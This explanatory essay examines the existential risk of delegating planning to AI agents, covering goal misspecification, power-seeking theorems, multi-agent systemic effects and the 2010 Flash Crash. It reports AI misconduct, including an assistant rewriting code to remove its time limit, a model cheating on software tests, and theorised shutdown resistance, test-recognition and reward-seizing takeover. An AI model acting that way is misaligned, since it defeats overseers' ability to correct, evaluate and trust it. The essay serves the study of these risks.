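# Unintended existential-scale effects of delegating planning to AI systems, and who is responsible for watching for them

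## Delegated planning, unintended effects and the duty to watch for them

Delegated planning means giving an AI system a goal and letting it work out the plan. For example, a person types "get me a better mobile phone contract", and the software compares the offers, signs up for one and cancels the old contract. A *planning agent* is an AI system that works out the steps to a goal it is given and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Most planning agents now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

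Researchers disagree about how much unintended harm such plans could do. Some fear that one very capable agent could cause a catastrophe while pursuing a harmless goal. Others worry more about millions of ordinary agents acting at once, and still others expect the damage to be limited and repairable. They also disagree about whether the people who set the goals, the companies that build the systems, or governments should watch for such harm.

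### What a user hands over

The phone contract example comes from *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025). In their version, the agent retrieves a list of contracts from a price-comparison website, selects the best, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges to pay the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. The user chose none of these steps, nor did they choose the website or the bank account, which the agent used because it had access to them. The same essay mentions an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to remove it by rewriting the code, a means few users would have approved.

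The user also delegates the decision about what to disregard, which is the easiest part to overlook. A friend asked to find a better phone contract would probably check whether anyone else's phone was on the current one. The goal "a better contract" doesn't cover this, and no goal could list everything that ought to stay as it is. Every plan leaves out nearly all of the world. People who make their own plans have some idea of what they are leaving out, which they mostly lose when they delegate.

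A system that only proposes a plan leaves more of this to people. A navigation app works out a route and the driver decides whether to take it, while a driverless car works out the route and drives it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compared seven definitions of an AI agent and found autonomy in all of them, which it explains as the ability to determine and execute a sequence of actions without step-by-step guidance. When a system only proposes, somebody has to read the plan before anything happens and can object to it, although people read carelessly. When an agent executes its own plan, people get that chance only if someone builds it in, for instance by making the agent ask before it spends money. Gabriel and colleagues note that an agent that asks too little makes serious mistakes, but asking too much takes away the convenience that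 people wanted from it.

### How long a task an agent can complete

The usual measure is the 50% time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent has an even chance of completing. (The agent itself is typically several times faster.) *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, though METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its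 task suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of June 2026, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat (METR 2026). METR introduced much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A cautious reading is that the best agents can complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take an expert two working days, and perhaps much longer ones.

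Those are tidy tasks, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. For the November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons in real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis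 under several assumptions and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For delegated planning, the weakness in judgment matters at least as much as the length of the task, because an agent needs judgment to tell whether a step will hurt somebody who has nothing to do with the task, and it may be able to complete a very long plan without being any good at that.

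### Errors, misuse, side effects and systemic effects

Discussions of harm from AI agents often run four things together. The phone contract can illustrate each.

An *error* is a failure to reach the goal. For example, the agent signs up for a contract that costs more than the old one, and the user finds out from the first bill.

A *misuse* is a harm that somebody intends. For example, a user might tell the agent to take out contracts in other people's names and resell the handsets, or an attacker might plant hidden instructions on the comparison website so that other people's agents sign up for a fraudulent offer.

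A *side effect* is a change in the world that a plan causes and that was no part of the goal. Say the agent finds a cheaper contract and cancels the old one, and the old one also covered the SIM card in the emergency alarm that the user's father wears. The alarm goes dead. By the standard of the goal the plan has succeeded, the bill is lower, and the user has no particular reason to look further. (Plenty of side effects are harmless, and some are welcome.)

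A *systemic effect* is an effect on a whole market, infrastructure or institution that arises from many actions together. Suppose 300,000 agents find the same cheap phone tariff on the same evening and all request a number transfer. The transfer system, which normally handles a few thousand requests a day, stalls, and people who have never used an agent lose their phone service. Each plan was sensible and would have done no damage alone.

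Whether an unintended result is an error or a side effect depends on how much one reads into the goal. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant sends it to people outside the in-house team. This is an error if the lawyer meant the brief to stay in-house, but if the lawyer never thought about it, the breach of privacy is a side effect. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses "failure" both for an agent that misses its objective and for one that reaches it in a harmful way. Using one word for both obscures a difference in who will notice, because a user will complain about an error but may be content with a result that harms someone else. The white paper does treat the effects of wide adoption separately, on the grounds that a focus on individual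 harms may not be enough to deal with them.

### Existential scale

The phone example involves nothing close to a threat to humanity. Two philosophers wrote the standard definitions for threats of that size. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

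Both definitions depend on what is lost from humanity's future, so the number of deaths alone does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. A plague that killed half of humanity would be worse than anything in recorded history, but it might not meet either definition if the survivors could rebuild. Both definitions do include a world in which everybody survives but nobody can ever change a terrible course. Ord calls this an unrecoverable dystopia and groups it with extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

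A permanent loss of control counts for the same reason. If AI systems ran the economy, the infrastructure and the armed forces in such a way that people could no longer overrule or replace them, people could not correct whatever was wrong with the arrangement. They might live well under such systems, but only as long as the systems happened to work in their favour, and they could not fix the problem if that changed. Such a loss of control therefore counts here even if people are comfortable, though by the letter of Bostrom's definition a comfortable future of that sort may not be a catastrophe. An effect is of *existential scale* if it is large enough to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including its control over its own future. Ten years without control, followed by a recovery, would be a disaster but not an existential one, although people living through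 the first year might have no way of telling whether the loss was permanent.

### The parties and what each can see

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three parties behind an agent. The *user* gives the agent its goal. The *deployer* puts the agent to work and grants it access to accounts and systems, and often also builds the software around the model. The *developer* trains the agent's underlying model. In their example of a scheduling assistant that runs on GPT-4, OpenAI is the developer because it trained the model. OpenAI is also a deployer because it runs the infrastructure, and it shares that role with the firm that designed and built the app. The customer who asks for an appointment is the user. They suggest that the division of responsibility may depend on the setting. For an agent that makes medical diagnoses, more responsibility may fall on the doctor when the agent is used in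 a hospital, and more on the app company when patients use it at home.

Two other parties are outside this chain. A *public authority* is a regulator, government institute or international body that acts for the public. *Outsiders* are the people and organisations that a plan affects without giving them a say, such as the father with the dead alarm or the phone company's other customers. Agents have already harmed outsiders.

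What a party can notice depends on which records it can read. *Run monitoring* means checking the plan and actions of one agent on one task. The user, the deployer or a second AI model reading the agent's log can do this, and any of them might catch the cancelled SIM card, provided that they have information about the alarm. *Fleet monitoring* means checking patterns across all the agents that run on one developer's models. A developer that did this would see tens of thousands of its agents heading for one tariff, which no user could see from a single run. *Cross-developer monitoring* means checking the combined effects of agents from different developers. It becomes necessary when the rush is spread over, say, six companies' agents and each company's share is too small to look unusual. Companies do not ordinarily read one another's logs, so some other body would have to combine the information.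 Gabriel and colleagues propose two steps towards this, an industry-wide system for reporting incidents and "regulatory agents", AI systems that would monitor other deployed agents.

### Watching and answering

Someone can be responsible in two senses. A *responsibility to watch* is a duty to look for side effects before any harm occurs and to act on what one finds. A *responsibility to answer* means being the one others blame, punish or make pay compensation after harm occurs.

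The responsibility to watch for an AI system's mistakes and the responsibility to answer for them can fall on different people. In November 2022 an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and in February 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the promise. If an airline instead hires an outside firm to run its chatbot, under a contract that obliges the firm to read a sample of the conversations every week and correct false promises, the firm is responsible for watching. But if the firm skips a week and a customer relies on a false promise, the airline may still have to answer to the customer, who has never heard of the firm.

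Shavit and colleagues give an example in which the duty to watch is less clear. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user discovers too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have done the shopping himself, and the airline could have required a human's consent to the sale. Each can blame the others, and whoever ends up paying may not reasonably have been able to prevent the purchase. The white paper argues that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody always has a motive to prevent it. On this view, accountability is partly a way to get people to watch for harm. It works best where the harm can be traced to someone who could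 have acted. Where nobody controlled the outcome or could have foreseen it, philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap*.

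## The view that one capable planner could cause a catastrophe

The oldest argument that a side effect of delegated planning could reach existential scale concerns a single agent that plans much better than the people who gave it its goal. In this argument, nobody intends harm, but the goal leaves out most of what people value, and the agent pursues it so effectively that the things left out are badly damaged. The agent also gathers resources and avoids interference, because both help with almost any goal. Tests before release don't reveal the danger, because an agent this capable can tell a test from real use.

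Each of these claims has its own evidence and its own critics, and some hold up much better than others.

### What a goal leaves out

In a 1960 article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. He wrote that people who use such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

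In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of very capable AI, uses a thought experiment to show why it is so hard to be sure that a specified goal rules out harmful plans. An "outcome pump" resets time until a specified outcome occurs, by whatever route physics allows. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so he sets it to favour futures in which her body is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a regret button and steers away from any future in which he presses it, but a burning beam falls on him before he can reach it.

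The owner never thought of an explosion because it was such a bad plan, so his request seemed safer than it was. Adding exceptions one at a time doesn't solve this problem. He wants his mother alive, but also unburnt and not traumatised, and he would sacrifice the family dog to save her but would not sacrifice another person. Which of these preferences matters depends on how the request is carried out, and nobody can foresee all the ways that could happen. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

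In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because trials on everybody are the fastest way to find out which compounds work.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test of this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best. Thorstad, a philosopher, told the model to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad thinks a system that understands language this well doesn't need its goals spelled out the way the outcome pump does.

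Yudkowsky had already responded to this kind of objection in a note he added to his essay in May 2024. He writes that he never claimed a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict what people value. His point is about how much the system's goals must specify. A system might predict that people would hate the tumours and still give this no weight. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can make this prediction. The answer is also some evidence of how it would act, because a language-model agent acts by writing text, and the same model produces its answers and its actions. But a model that answers a question well may still behave differently forty steps into a task that it is about to fail.

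What a system pursues also depends on what its developers score during training. Thorstad collects examples of how this goes wrong. One agent was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He points out that many such examples come from very simple systems and that none approaches the scale of a catastrophe.

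It is hard to dispute that stated goals are incomplete. It is still an open question how much of the missing detail a capable language model fills in by itself and then acts on, though today's models clearly fill in a great deal.

### What strong optimisation does to the rest

An incomplete goal does little damage if the planner settles for the first decent plan, but it causes trouble if the planner optimises, which here means searching for the plan that scores highest.

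*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this. The model describes the state of the world by L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person can specify only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. A robot receives a score that depends on those J alone, and it keeps changing the world to raise the score as high as possible. The model assumes almost nothing else about how the robot works.

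Their example is a recommendation system for online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of all four. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers give the system only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, then levels off and eventually falls below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

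In a simpler example with invented numbers, a planner divides twelve units of a resource among three things, a, b and c. Welfare is ln a + ln b + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of something adds less welfare than the one before. The planner's goal includes only a and b, so its score is ln a + ln b. It therefore takes units from c and splits them equally between a and b.

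| c | a and b, each | Score on the stated goal | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 5.995 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

Cutting c from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the score by about 0.015 and lowers welfare by nearly 2.3. A planner that ignored small gains would not take this step, but an optimiser does, because moving units out of c always raises the score. Early results can also be misleading. If the planner starts with 2 units each for a and b and 8 for c, welfare begins at 3.47 and climbs to 4.16 as units leave c, so a user who checks at that point will be pleased. By the time c is down to 1, welfare is lower than it was at the start.

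Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for any fixed goal that leaves something out, whatever algorithm the robot uses, provided that trade-offs eventually turn bad and some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Formally, the condition on trade-offs is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Logarithms have this effect. If welfare were simply a + b + c, every division would give 12, and emptying c would not lower welfare. The table illustrates the second condition. If something kept c from dropping below 1, the planner could push welfare down only to 3.41. Without such a limit on c, welfare can fall indefinitely.

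Many things in the real world, including laws, locked doors and other people's objections, work like such a floor because they limit what a planner can take. An agent that handles phone contracts can't reach anything whose loss would threaten humanity. The theorem is therefore alarming only for a planner that can get past these limits. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which summarizes the referees' opinions, records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

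The same paper describes two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. A higher score then always means higher utility, but a large set of unlisted things is hard to protect. The second is for the person to replace the goal at regular intervals. Utility keeps improving as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and each new goal names whatever the person cares about most at that moment. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Replacing the goal also works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't hinder them when they change its goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals for limiting how strongly a system optimises instead.

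In the model, people can prevent the damage if they can see what is happening and change the goal. Much depends on whether a very capable planner would let them.

### Power as a means to almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that systems with very different goals would adopt some of the same means, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom's list, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) reproduces, consists of self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. One of his examples is a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would always help it, and people who might switch it off would be a threat. Stuart Russell illustrates self-preservation with a robot told to fetch coffee, which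 it can't do if it's "dead".

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). An agent in their model moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward that depends on the state it is in. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step, and the agent always follows the best possible policy for its rewards. They define the power of a state s as

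Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts optimally, and R(s) is the reward for s. E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Roughly, a state has high power if an agent in it could score well on many different goals.

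Suppose the options open from state s include a relabelled copy of the options open from state t. Turner and colleagues show that s then has at least as much power as t for most reward functions, where "most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards over the states. They also show that a move to s is at least as likely to be optimal as a move to t, provided that no other move leads to the same places. For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off or in either of two corners of a room, and these three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and a corner has it in the other four. With a thousand corners, being switched off would have the highest reward in only one in 1,001 of the possible orders.

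Turner and colleagues infer from results like these that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture, without proving it, that the agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

Thorstad thinks the theorems fall well short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe, because an agent may not pursue power even when power would help it reach its goals. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An existential catastrophe requires an agent that wants power so much, and cares so little about the consequences, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

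He also objects to counting states. Suppose developers replace the single switched-off state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave, and everything it can do there is harmless. By the theorem, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland, so developers could remove the danger by teaching agents about it. This sounds silly, presumably because a clever agent would see that being anywhere in Dreamland is much the same as being off. If so, the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would choose. The shuffling has a similar weakness. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, or help her across, and most ways of shuffling the person's values over these outcomes favour a crime. Nobody concludes that people who help are lucky not to be criminals, because upbringing,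 like the training of an agent, doesn't shuffle values at random.

J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to reach a related conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that even an agent whose desires are drawn at random will be biased towards options that leave less to chance, keep its desires intact and give it more choices later. He found no comparable bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He argues that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

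Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim against both of them. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and assumes total ignorance about which outcomes it prefers. If one branch lets the agent do everything that another branch does and more, the agent is at least as likely to take it. But many options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, which leaves a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the others fine will choose A to rule it out. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the others will choose B, because a half is better than a third. Neither option gives more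 power regardless of the agent's goals, so someone who doesn't know those goals can't predict which option it will choose.

Tarsney's analysis becomes more worrying when near-absolute power is within reach. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty would do well by almost any goal, so it would have reason to seek such power unless the attempt required a great sacrifice or it already expected to do very well without it. He thinks this convergence on power may have relatively little predictive value in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful can't expect to gain near-absolute power and trying to seize power is very risky.

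*The Veto Variable* contains another reply to Gallow. It derives an agent's incentive to avoid human override from premises about persistence rather than from randomly drawn goals, so objections to how the goals are drawn don't apply. It also concedes that an incentive of known direction but unknown size isn't a prediction.

A planner might also come to seek power without instrumental convergence, if its developers mistakenly reward useful intermediate steps as well as the final result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) presents a small model in which even a slight reward for reaching an intermediate goal makes the highest-scoring policy stay there and never go on to the final goal. If the intermediate goal were money or influence, the agent would keep collecting it for its own sake. The model's numbers were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it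 occurs in real training.

The critics seem right that we can learn little from the theorems about an agent whose values have been shaped by training. But Gallow and Thorstad claim only that the case for catastrophic power-seeking is weak, and neither has shown that a very capable planner would not seek power. As Tarsney says, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

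### A planner that can recognise a test

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that safety testing before release is unlikely to work for the most capable long-term planning agents. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defined these agents in an interview with the Center for AI Policy as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. The central example is a reinforcement learning agent, which receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts its behaviour to get more.

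Such an agent depends on people for its reward, and people can withhold it. Cohen's argument about what follows, made in an earlier paper and summarised in the interview, rests on explicit assumptions. He assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and that it gathers information whenever the benefit justifies the effort. It can't rule out in advance that tampering with its own reward would be worthwhile, and it can find out without enormous effort. He also assumes that some series of actions would give it control of human infrastructure. If all this holds, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control and set its reward to the maximum. Its remaining incentive would then be to prevent interruptions. The chance of an interruption never falls to zero, so the agent could always reduce it by using more energy, and Cohen thinks human extinction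 would be a likely side effect.

To test for this, somebody has to give the agent an opportunity to escape human control, a dilemma that CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from a Berkeley research centre, describes. If the opportunity is real, the agent may use it. If it is fake, the test works only on agents that don't notice, and an agent that does notice has every reason to behave well until its release. Cohen expects that trickery of this sort could work for years on the best systems of the day, and fill hundreds of papers, without being of any relevance to the first system that sees through it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, adds that an agent could simply act harmlessly until a set date, by which time it would already be in use. (People do much the same in job interviews, he notes.)

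The argument is a good reason to distrust a clean test result, and a stronger one the better a system is at recognising tests. But it can't establish the danger by itself. An agent with no objectionable aims will pass a test whether or not it recognises it, so how much hidden danger to expect still depends on the claims about goals and power. The argument also makes the view harder to refute, because good behaviour by a very capable agent becomes only weak evidence against it.

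Cohen doesn't say that every capable planner would be dangerous. He has proposed a design in which the agent works in a sealed room with one person and cares only about the reward it gets during the current session. The session ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect that reward. He admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for many uses, and says some long-term planners would be "magnificent". But nobody yet knows how to make one that could escape human control and reliably wouldn't, so he and his co-authors want governments to forbid the most capable long-term planners.

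### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, combined these ideas into a single argument with a probability attached. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would do for those plans. He judges each step on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

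1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and with a high impact, say more than a trillion dollars of damage.
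5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe.

In April 2021 he put the chance that all six come true at about 5%, and he called the estimate subjective and highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

An estimate of this form is very sensitive to small changes in the probability assigned to each step. Assigning 60% to every step gives a total of 4.7%, while assigning 70% gives 11.8%. (These round numbers are for illustration and aren't Carlsmith's own.) Two people whose totals differ by a factor of ten may therefore have no dramatic disagreement about any single step.

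Thorstad's criticism applies to the claims that safe systems are much harder to build and that some deployed systems will seek power, since both are usually defended by appeal to instrumental convergence. He mentions other critics who doubt that systems this capable will be feasible by 2070, or who deny that a future without humanity must be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument doesn't need a single planner. He adds up the power-seeking of all such systems, and he puts less emphasis than some earlier writers on one actor coming to dominate the world.

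### Whether language-model agents optimise in this sense

The planner in these arguments searches for whatever serves its goal best and sticks to that goal for a long time. The agents people use in 2026 run on language models, and it isn't obvious that they work like this. In his 2024 interview, Cohen called the language models of the time an "unholy hybrid". Their strength came from imitating human text, and he considered the reinforcement learning algorithms that developers added not very good. He considers imitation much safer, because a system that gets better at imitating people only becomes more like them. On this account, GPT-4o turned down the tumours because a person would have done so.

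By 2025 this description was somewhat out of date. Osogami describes models that developers have optimised specifically for reasoning, and agents that search through many possible plans before they act. Some use tree search, which explores branching sequences of steps, and others generate several answers and keep the best. Both methods are optimisation, even if the model that writes the candidates learned by imitation. An agent that drafts a thousand plans and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to choose a plan that exploits whatever the score leaves out. Osogami has a similar worry about many copies of an agent working on one problem, since each additional copy makes it more likely that one of them will find a loophole and violate a critical constraint.

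The cheating that METR's evaluators had to allow for in GPT-5.6 Sol looks like a small case of this, since cheating is an easy way to raise the score on a software test. But a model that cheats on a test doesn't necessarily pursue a single goal from one task to the next. Tarsney assumes in his proofs that agents maximise the expected value of a fixed set of preferences, and he is sceptical of the argument that training must eventually make them do so. Thorstad likewise notes that it may not be obvious that AI agents have goals and optimise them in the way many arguments for power-seeking assume.

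Present agents most likely optimise hard where a computer can score the result and much more loosely where success is a matter of judgment. Gaining power over people and keeping it for years against resistance is about as far from an automatically scored task as a plan can be, so there is reason to doubt that today's agents would be any good at it. That reason gets weaker as developers learn to train agents on longer tasks, and the time horizons METR measures have been growing quickly.

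## The view that many ordinary planners together could cause one

Some researchers think that very large numbers of ordinary AI agents, roughly like those people already use, could together cause an existential catastrophe. Each agent would carry out a reasonable plan for its own user, but the combined effect of the plans would be harmful. Instrumental convergence hardly matters to this argument, which works even if no agent seeks power or is capable of taking it.

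The argument depends on two other claims. The first is that individually harmless plans can together produce a systemic effect, which has already happened in financial markets. The second is that some such effect could become large and lasting enough to reach existential scale, and the evidence for this is much weaker.

### Ten thousand sensible orders

An invented example shows how little has to go wrong. Suppose 10,000 firms each use and order 100 parts a week, a million in all, from suppliers who can together make 1,020,000. Each firm then hands its ordering to a planning agent with the instruction never to run out, and each agent adds 5% as a precaution. Orders rise to 1,050,000, 30,000 more than the suppliers can make. If the suppliers divide the parts evenly, every firm receives 102 of the 105 it ordered.

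The agents now have evidence of a shortage. Each is still trying to get 105 parts, but the suppliers delivered only 97.1% of its last order, so it divides 105 by 0.971 and orders 108.

| Week | Each firm's order | Total orders | Parts each firm receives | Share of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 105 | 1,050,000 | 102 | 97% |
| 2 | 108.1 | 1,081,000 | 102 | 94% |
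| 3 | 111.3 | 1,113,000 | 102 | 92% |
| 25 | 210.5 | 2,105,000 | 102 | 48% |

Orders grow by a factor of 105/102 each week and double in about 24 weeks. Over that time the firms' needs don't change, and the suppliers make as many parts as they can.

A manager who read one agent's log in the second week would find nothing to object to. The firm needs 100 parts. Its supplier fell short last week, so the agent ordered a little more, since five spare parts cost far less than a stopped assembly line. The other 9,999 logs contain the same reasoning, and it is sound in each of them because one firm's extra parts make no difference to the total. Run monitoring would therefore flag none of the orders. The shortage comes from the sum of all the firms' orders, which no single firm's log contains.

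An attentive agent might notice that its firm receives 102 parts and uses only 100, and leave its order alone. But sharing the parts out evenly was a generous assumption. If the suppliers fill orders as they come in, 9,714 firms get all 105 parts and the last 286 get almost nothing, in a week when the suppliers made 20,000 more parts than all the firms could use. Those 286 agents then have every reason to order more, and earlier. (Human buyers do this too. Supply-chain researchers call it shortage gaming.)

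Whether adding 5% is prudent depends on how many other firms do it. If only 4,000 firms did, orders would total 1,020,000 and every firm would get what it ordered. Critch and Russell (2023) make the same point in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, with the example of a bot that suggests a lunch break in Central Park. The advice gives one person a relaxing walk, but the park becomes terribly crowded if a million people follow it at once. They conclude that an AI system should know roughly how many copies of it are running and generally act more cautiously the more there are. In the parts example, an agent would also have to know about other developers' agents.

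### How the plans combine

The parts example involves three mechanisms: the agents react alike, compete for one resource, and respond to the results of each other's actions. A fourth mechanism is slower. As AI agents take over decisions, people lose their role.

Agents are likely to react alike because software is easy to copy and many products run on a few underlying models. Ten thousand human purchasing managers would vary more. Some would add 2%, others would forget, and a few would ring the supplier to ask what was going on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than forty researchers, lists this sameness as one way failures spread through a network of agents.

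Differences between AI systems can also cause trouble. For the same report, the researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. The result isn't very surprising, since the researchers had taught the models conflicting rules, but it shows that two systems can each follow their own rules correctly and still block an ambulance.

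Competition for a resource causes harm even when every agent is faithful to its user, because the users want different things. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome among parties with partly overlapping interests that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared fishing ground.

When agents respond to each other, a small disturbance can grow. Critch and Russell imagine a free program that predicts whether a person will be arrested in the next year. Employers use it to reject applicants, and some rejected applicants can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests seem to confirm the predictions. The employers and the police are each using what looks like the best information available.

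All of this becomes harder to notice as people lose their role in planning. In the parts example, the purchasing managers might have spotted the problem, since they knew the suppliers and talked to other buyers. Once agents have done the ordering for a few years, the firms may have nobody left with that knowledge.

Hammond and colleagues also describe another danger from groups of agents, collusion, in which agents cooperate where they ought to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high. *Colosseum* (2026) is about auditing for collusion in systems whose agents are meant to work together. Such an audit might catch agents that coordinate by exchanging messages, as a large group did in July 2026, but it would probably miss the parts shortage, where no agent contacts another.

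### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented real case, the market events of 6 May 2010, involved much simpler programs than today's agents. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released the main findings of their joint official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, on 30 September 2010.

Share prices were already falling that day on bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers had trouble finding buyers. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and investors can sell it to protect themselves against falling share prices. The regulators didn't name the investor, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed,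 a fund company.

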